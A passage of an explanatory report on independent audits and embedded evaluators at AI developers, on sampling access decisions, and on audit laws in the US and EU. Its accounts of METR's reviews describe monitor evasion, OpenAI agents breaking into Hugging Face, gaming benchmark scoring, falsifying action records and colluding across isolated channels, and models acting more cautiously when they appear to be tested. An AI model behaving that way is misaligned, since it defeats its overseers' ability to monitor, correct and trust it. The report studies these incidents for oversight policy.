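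Auditors who stay at a company for a long time may lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators who go to staff drinks on Fridays to find it harder to criticise their new friends. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators between reviews, or having the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings. With rotation, though, each new evaluator must learn the company's systems from scratch.

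The three minimum areas all concern a company's internal use of AI, which Charnock and colleagues chose partly because recent incidents had exposed weaknesses there. An embedded team could cover all three without ever examining a border agency's exception. The paper also calls for broader assessments, but a company that wants its embedded evaluators to check decisions about customers would need to include those decisions in the agreement.

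### Sampling access decisions

A large developer may make thousands of access decisions a year, too many for an auditor to re-examine individually. A random sample can still support a precise statement about all of them.

Let p be the share of all decisions that break the access rule. If the auditor picks one decision at random, the chance that it complies is 1 − p. If the auditor picks n decisions independently, the chance that every one complies is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if p were as high as some chosen limit, a clean result would have no more than a 5% chance of occurring. The sample size comes from solving

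(1 − p)^n = 0.05

for n, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 5%, p is 0.05 and n is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 decisions. For a limit of 1%, n is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

If all 59 decisions in the random sample comply, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all decisions break the rule. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If 5% or more of all decisions did break the rule, a random sample of 59 would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of containing no violations. If one of the 59 breaks the rule, the auditor can report with the same confidence only that fewer than about 8% of all decisions do.

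Even when a sample contains no violations, the unread files may contain harmful ones. If the developer made 2,000 decisions, "fewer than 5%" allows up to 99 violations and "fewer than 1%" allows up to 19, any of which might have given a criminal an attack tool. Auditors should therefore read every file in the most dangerous categories and sample the routine ones. Exceptions for government customers are probably few enough to read in full.

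The calculation fails if the company chooses the sample. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions break the rule. A random sample of 59 would miss every violation only about twice in a thousand tries. But a company that picks the files can hand over 59 with no violations every time, so the auditor learns nothing about the other 941.

Random selection does not help if the company's list of decisions is incomplete. Suppose the company lists the 900 decisions that complied and leaves off the 100 that did not. The auditor would find no violations even by checking all 900 files. The auditor's statement would be accurate for the listed decisions but not for the company's decisions as a whole.

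The auditor therefore needs a second list from another source. The developer's software has to store which accounts have reduced safeguards in order to apply them. An auditor could find approvals missing from the official list by starting with those accounts and asking for the file behind each one. The auditor could also check invoices and contracts. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing public with private documents and protecting employees who report omissions. These methods would still miss a copy of the model that the company ran for one customer on separate computers and left out of its ordinary records. Ruling that out would require the hardware checks and accounting of computing use found at the higher assurance levels.

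### Who pays, selects, dismisses and publishes

An auditor who finds a missing file also has to be willing to report it. That willingness depends on who pays, selects and can dismiss the auditor, and on who controls what the auditor publishes. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This addresses payment, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators to admit. It has chosen METR, the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the professional-services firm Accenture.

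Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have technical skills that are hard to find, and they don't have to depend on fees from the companies they review. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Funding on that scale can make an evaluator financially independent if it doesn't come from the companies under review. But the evaluator still needs those companies to give it access, and may worry that it won't be invited back if it publishes a harsh report.

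*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this conflict of interest, but the conflict remains. SE Gyges thinks that an accountant's independence rules would probably force METR to withdraw.

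Accounting-style firms have stricter formal rules. They commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees, and they must keep auditing separate from consulting. A specialist firm might struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading AI developers. The client also usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients.

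Accountants would also need help with the technology. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies but does not conduct them. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), he suggested that audit teams could combine people from audit firms, security-testing firms, AI safety nonprofits and universities.

Public inspectors depend least on the company. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, that each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and that examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The law gives these inspectors their access, so the company cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome finding. Some senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But governments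 have trouble hiring and keeping AI specialists. A public inspector may also work for the same government as the customer, so one reviewing the border agency's exception would need to be independent of both the agency and the developer.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors overseen by a public supervisor, similar to the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The supervisor could inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of firms that do poor work. They also want research into other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on how well these work. If the body that collected a levy also assigned the auditors, developers could no longer choose a lenient one.

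### Can audit methods keep up with the models?

An independent auditor may still be working with outdated methods, because traditional standards take years to revise and models can change substantially within months. Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they are becoming harder to detect. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor's tests could therefore make a model look safer than it is for ordinary customers.

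Brundage and colleagues reply that the goals of an audit can stay fixed while its methods change. A standard would say what auditors must establish, and auditors would keep updating their tests. Expiry conditions and continuous monitoring would limit the harm from relying on outdated results. The plan is reasonable but incomplete. There is no agreement on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review, and specialists disagree about how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would reveal new problems before they cause harm.

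The objection that testing methods have trouble keeping up with new models is weaker for audits of decisions. An auditor can find out by ordinary investigation whether a water utility signed an authorisation or a manager overruled a reviewer, and that will still work when the next model arrives. The objection applies again when a decision relied on a test of the model. An auditor could establish that the developer measured how often its model confused two travellers before it granted the border agency's exception, but would need those same testing methods to judge whether the measurement was any good.

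## What have the first outside reviews inside AI companies shown?

METR completed three outside reviews between March and October 2026, two at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Redwood Research helped with one of them. Because METR carried out all three, the results also reflect one organisation's interests and methods. The reviews cover how AI models behave and how well the companies contain them, but not the companies' decisions about customers.

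### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch and restrict its internal AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Anthropic gave him substantial access to those systems and made staff available to answer questions, according to METR (2026). He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic soon patched. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims Anthropic had published about the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

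Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version. In May METR published more of his findings. He thought Anthropic's monitoring would very likely catch, within days or weeks, at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend). But he expected some individual attacks to get through, and much of his confidence depended on the models not knowing how the monitoring worked.

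The models of the time also seemed to be poor attackers. In one test, they had to tell good ideas for evading Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best model scored 59%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A human specialist got about 90% right on a sample of 12 questions.

One person did this review, which covered some of the company's systems as they were in early March. It is less reassuring about later models, because part of the good news was that the models could not yet exploit the weaknesses Rein found.

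### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cyber-attack benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed.

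The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though the investigators saw only small-scale tests of this.

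The investigators' findings depended on what OpenAI gave them. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search that brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. To check whether the larger set was complete, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

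The investigation had other limits. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Many transcripts were so long that the team had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though it described them as often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, one of the models that took part in the incident. The agents under investigation may also have gained the ability to alter the message records before OpenAI copied them. METR thought it unlikely they had done so but could not rule it out.

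The most important limit was the scope. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar unsanctioned message boards that agents had used during training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did over those weeks, but much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI had guarded against it.

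OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote 30 excerpts from the models' written reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find problems it has missed. In July Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR in August when it came across a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might not have found this incident without METR's request. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found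 no others of similar severity.

### Low risk, inadequate evidence

METR's October review took much less work than the other two. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers called "relatively lightweight", was based entirely on the internal version of a report Anthropic had written in August. They could judge Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence it presented, but they had no wider access to check that evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

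Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills needed to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

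METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

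These judgements are compatible because a model that cannot carry out a complicated attack in secret poses little risk of one, even if nobody can establish whether it would try. But that reason for confidence weakens as models improve, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Once a model has those abilities, the case for low risk has to rest on the evidence about alignment and safeguards. METR found that evidence inadequate, which a reader would not learn from its agreement with Anthropic alone.

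### The access terms announced since

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge soon after. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published quite different terms.

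Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

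OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them, and will consider whether anyone could detect such plans in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

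| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Limited to the agreed work. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
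| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information. For Transluce, this means intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce may report refused requests and say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

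On paper, Anthropic's terms give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee level" access Altman promised, and Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's pledge. The pilot may still lead to access closer to what he promised, as OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

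The restriction on internal models could matter a great deal, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model during its pilot, it could not publish the result. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions that OpenAI's staff and executives have not resolved. That lets Transluce take its findings and disputes above the managers it is assessing, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

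It is not yet clear how well Anthropic's narrow redaction categories will work. They did not apply to the study of AI-driven research that METR published on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from that study, saying its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate commercial concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but it can cover almost anything interesting about how a leading AI company works. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A fair test of the new terms will be whether later reports can discuss more of such evidence.

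### Does this amount to oversight?

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic had already argued that where it cannot publish information itself, evaluators with deep access can report evidence and reasoned conclusions, and that this should narrow the gap between what outsiders and the company understand.

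Anthropic makes a good case for better information, but oversight usually also requires the power to make a company do something it would prefer not to do. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, who have legal powers that METR lacks. The reviews so far have worked through persuasion. Anthropic patched some of the flaws Rein found, and OpenAI handed over more transcripts when METR explained why the first set was inadequate. Both companies were willing to cooperate, so neither case shows what happens when a company refuses.

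Dependence on a company's goodwill can also affect what evaluators write. In its account of the Hugging Face investigation, METR disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and doing so makes METR more trustworthy in one respect. The disclosure also confirms that voluntary access has a drawback even when the company pays no fee and vetoes nothing.

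### Decisions about customers remain unchecked

The three reviews covered model behaviour and internal safeguards. None examined who gets access to restricted capabilities, which governments receive exceptions or when a company reports a user to the police. The part of Anthropic's report that METR reviewed in October covers use by outside customers, but it deals with whether a misaligned model might cause harm while working for them, not whether Anthropic should have accepted a particular customer.

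The new agreements may not change this soon. Neither Apollo Research's four areas of study nor Transluce's plan includes decisions about customers. METR's remit at Anthropic is wider. Amodei said, in a passage quoted by SE Gyges, that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and a promise not to allow domestic surveillance is a commitment in the ordinary sense. METR could reasonably ask to see the files on government exceptions. But Anthropic could then require METR to redact customer data and legally privileged material, and the files are likely to contain plenty of both. The public might learn little more than that METR had read them.

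For now, outsiders have no independent evidence on whether Anthropic properly weighed its five factors before granting each exception, or whether the people who admit customers to cyber programmes check those customers' authorisations. They also don't know whether OpenAI's staff applied the company's own threshold when it decided in June 2025 not to alert the police to Jesse Van Rootselaar. The reviews of internal safeguards can't fill these gaps, because a company might contain its own agents well and still give a dangerous tool to the wrong customer.

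The Hugging Face investigation suggests how outsiders could review such a decision. They would agree with the company on a short list of questions, obtain the records for a fixed period, interview the people involved and spot-check for missing files. For the June 2025 decision they would need the flagged conversations, the reviewers' notes, any messages to executives and the wording of the threshold at the time. This would be far less material than 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators could read all of it themselves. They would need to know more about threat assessment and privacy law than about machine learning, so METR might not be the right organisation to do it.

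OpenAI would also have to agree. It reached an agreement with METR 16 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face, but it may be slower to invite outsiders to examine a decision that it is defending in several lawsuits.

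## Who requires outside audits, and do such requirements work?

No American law yet requires AI developers to let outsiders audit their safety decisions, so OpenAI can decline an outside review of its Tumbler Ridge decision. Illinois will be the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028. California and New York make developers disclose their safety practices but let them decide whether to have outside checks. The EU has a voluntary code linked to a binding law, and the White House has a pledge from six companies.

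| | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the main duties apply only to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds; the audit applies only above the revenue threshold | Companies that sign and whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10^25 operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) |
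| What outsiders examine | Whatever the developer asks them to | Compliance with the law, or at least with its rules on safety frameworks | The model's systemic risks, with exceptions | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer | The company |
| What is published | A safety framework and, at each release, a report that includes the role of any outside evaluators | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the company's framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Auditors report to a board committee |
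| Maximum penalty | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code itself; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Start | California: January 2026. New York: January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 | Code: July 2025. Fines: August 2026 | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

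### Disclosure in California and New York

Both states require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than an audit mandate. A developer that rarely uses third parties for this can comply by accurately describing that practice.

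New York considered requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, with a published summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists this audit among the act's duties. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final New York and California laws omit the requirement, even though California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits.

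*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen the organisations that would do this verification. New York may have an advantage because its amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience of examining companies.

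### The Illinois audit

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act.

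Law firms differ in how they describe the scope of the audit. Latham & Watkins says the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, describes "an independent audit of compliance" with one section, which covers safety frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds more like testing the model. On DLA Piper's reading, an auditor could find a developer compliant without checking whether it had reported its safety incidents on time.

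The audit also depends on what the developer has written. The framework section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework covering topics such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance. If the framework contains only general language, the auditor will have little to check.

The law also doesn't cover most of the decisions that concern people like the engineer whose visa application the border agency refused. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes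 lawful federal government activity.

The engineer's case is far below that threshold. OpenAI's decision not to alert the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar would also fall outside it, however many people she had killed, because she was a human attacker with ordinary weapons. Even carelessly giving a criminal a powerful hacking model might fall outside the definition if the criminal directed the attack. An auditor could examine these decisions if the developer had included them in its framework, but the law does not require the developer to include them.

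The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The report must explain the auditor's methods, describe material deviations from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. These requirements are useful, but the developer also sends a redacted copy to the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the act. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard for an auditor to write a report detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the audit.

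### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, provides for outside tests of models rather than audits of companies. Companies can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

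A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means the shortage weakens the requirement.

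The full results go to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may get only summaries. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking those rules since August 2026, so it has had only a few months to use that power.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that those controls work, and so should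 an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (accord quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). As in Illinois, the emphasis is on dangerous models, and the four layers don't cover exceptions for governments or reports to the police.

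The words "auditor or evaluator" are so broad that a narrow test of one model might count. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the promise with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

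The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

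These deadlines come in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. That could work well if the auditor helps find weaknesses in the standards, but an auditor who helps write them would later be checking their own work. The audit itself also has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet every published date and have no findings a year later.

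Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the agreement is in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

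### Proposals for federal rules

In June 2026, before the accord existed, Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but that review is also voluntary. When the companies signed the accord, Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and Trump opposed a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House task force report.

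Two weeks before the signing, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. In their letter, the signatories argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They want the government to write the safety standards and states to remain free to go further.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal, would have agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at major banks and nuclear plants. The proposal would fix a weakness of the Illinois law, under which a developer largely writes the rules that its auditor applies.

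Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a different arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join that authority, and it can fine or expel them, so the comparison implies more compulsion than the accord contains.

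Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) goes further in one respect by calling for a law that requires government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside internal tests and independent assessment. Microsoft is not among the accord's six signatories. But a government test before release would reveal little about whom a company later allows to use restricted capabilities.

### What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software

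Older audit laws offer some evidence of what mandatory audits achieve. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tools.

The auditor mainly calculates the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The law requires an employer only to publish the ratio, not to stop using a tool with a low one.

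In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the city's rules roughly means that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. The employer decides whether its own tool meets that test and does not have to publish its reasoning. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may use no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

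The 18 audit reports could reflect excellent or very poor compliance, depending on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 5% did, about 20 had to publish an audit, and the 18 reports would suggest that roughly nine in ten complied. If half did, about 196 had to publish one, and fewer than one in ten complied. An outsider cannot tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

The employers' discretion may also have affected which results became public. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with poor results may have decided, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that the law didn't cover their tools. Either way, job applicants can't treat the published reports as a representative sample of the software that employers use.

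A more active regulator could have demanded the missing information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors tested how the city's 311 helpline handled complaints about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

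The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These may not all be actual violations, and one company can account for several, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap. It suggests that the department's staff either lacked the expertise to recognise problems or didn't look very hard.

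Relying on complaints was never likely to work well, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of it. The fines were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

### What the EU's platform audits found

The EU's Digital Services Act shows that a government can get every company it targets to undergo an audit. The act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them by name, so a company can't exempt itself. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

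Each designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The audit reports become public, although companies can remove confidential material. Breaking the act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

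The first large group of companies published their reports in late November 2024. Most of the auditors worked for large accounting and consulting firms, such as Deloitte, EY and KPMG. The auditors judged that the platforms met many of their duties but also recorded failures. This is some evidence that auditors will criticise a company even when it chooses and pays them.

In several reports, the auditors declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was cautious, since the Commission might soon fine a platform that an auditor had cleared. But it left readers with no independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

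One of these investigations led to a penalty in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, its inadequate archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so it found these violations without help from the platform's auditor.

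Researchers had foreseen some of the weaknesses. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Taming the Few* (2021), warned that auditors might become too close to the platforms because so few companies would be paying them. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), the legal scholar Daphne Keller argued that audits push platforms towards whatever is easy to standardise and count, even though decisions about speech often depend on judgement.

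The act's vague standards make this problem worse. Platforms must handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, for example, but the act sets no deadline. The platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If it regards three weeks as timely, the auditor has to decide whether that is reasonable, with little official guidance. An auditor who simply accepts the benchmark may certify that the platform meets a standard it chose for itself. An AI company's auditor would face the same difficulty in judging whether safeguards for a government customer are "adequate".

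### What separates a working duty from a paper one

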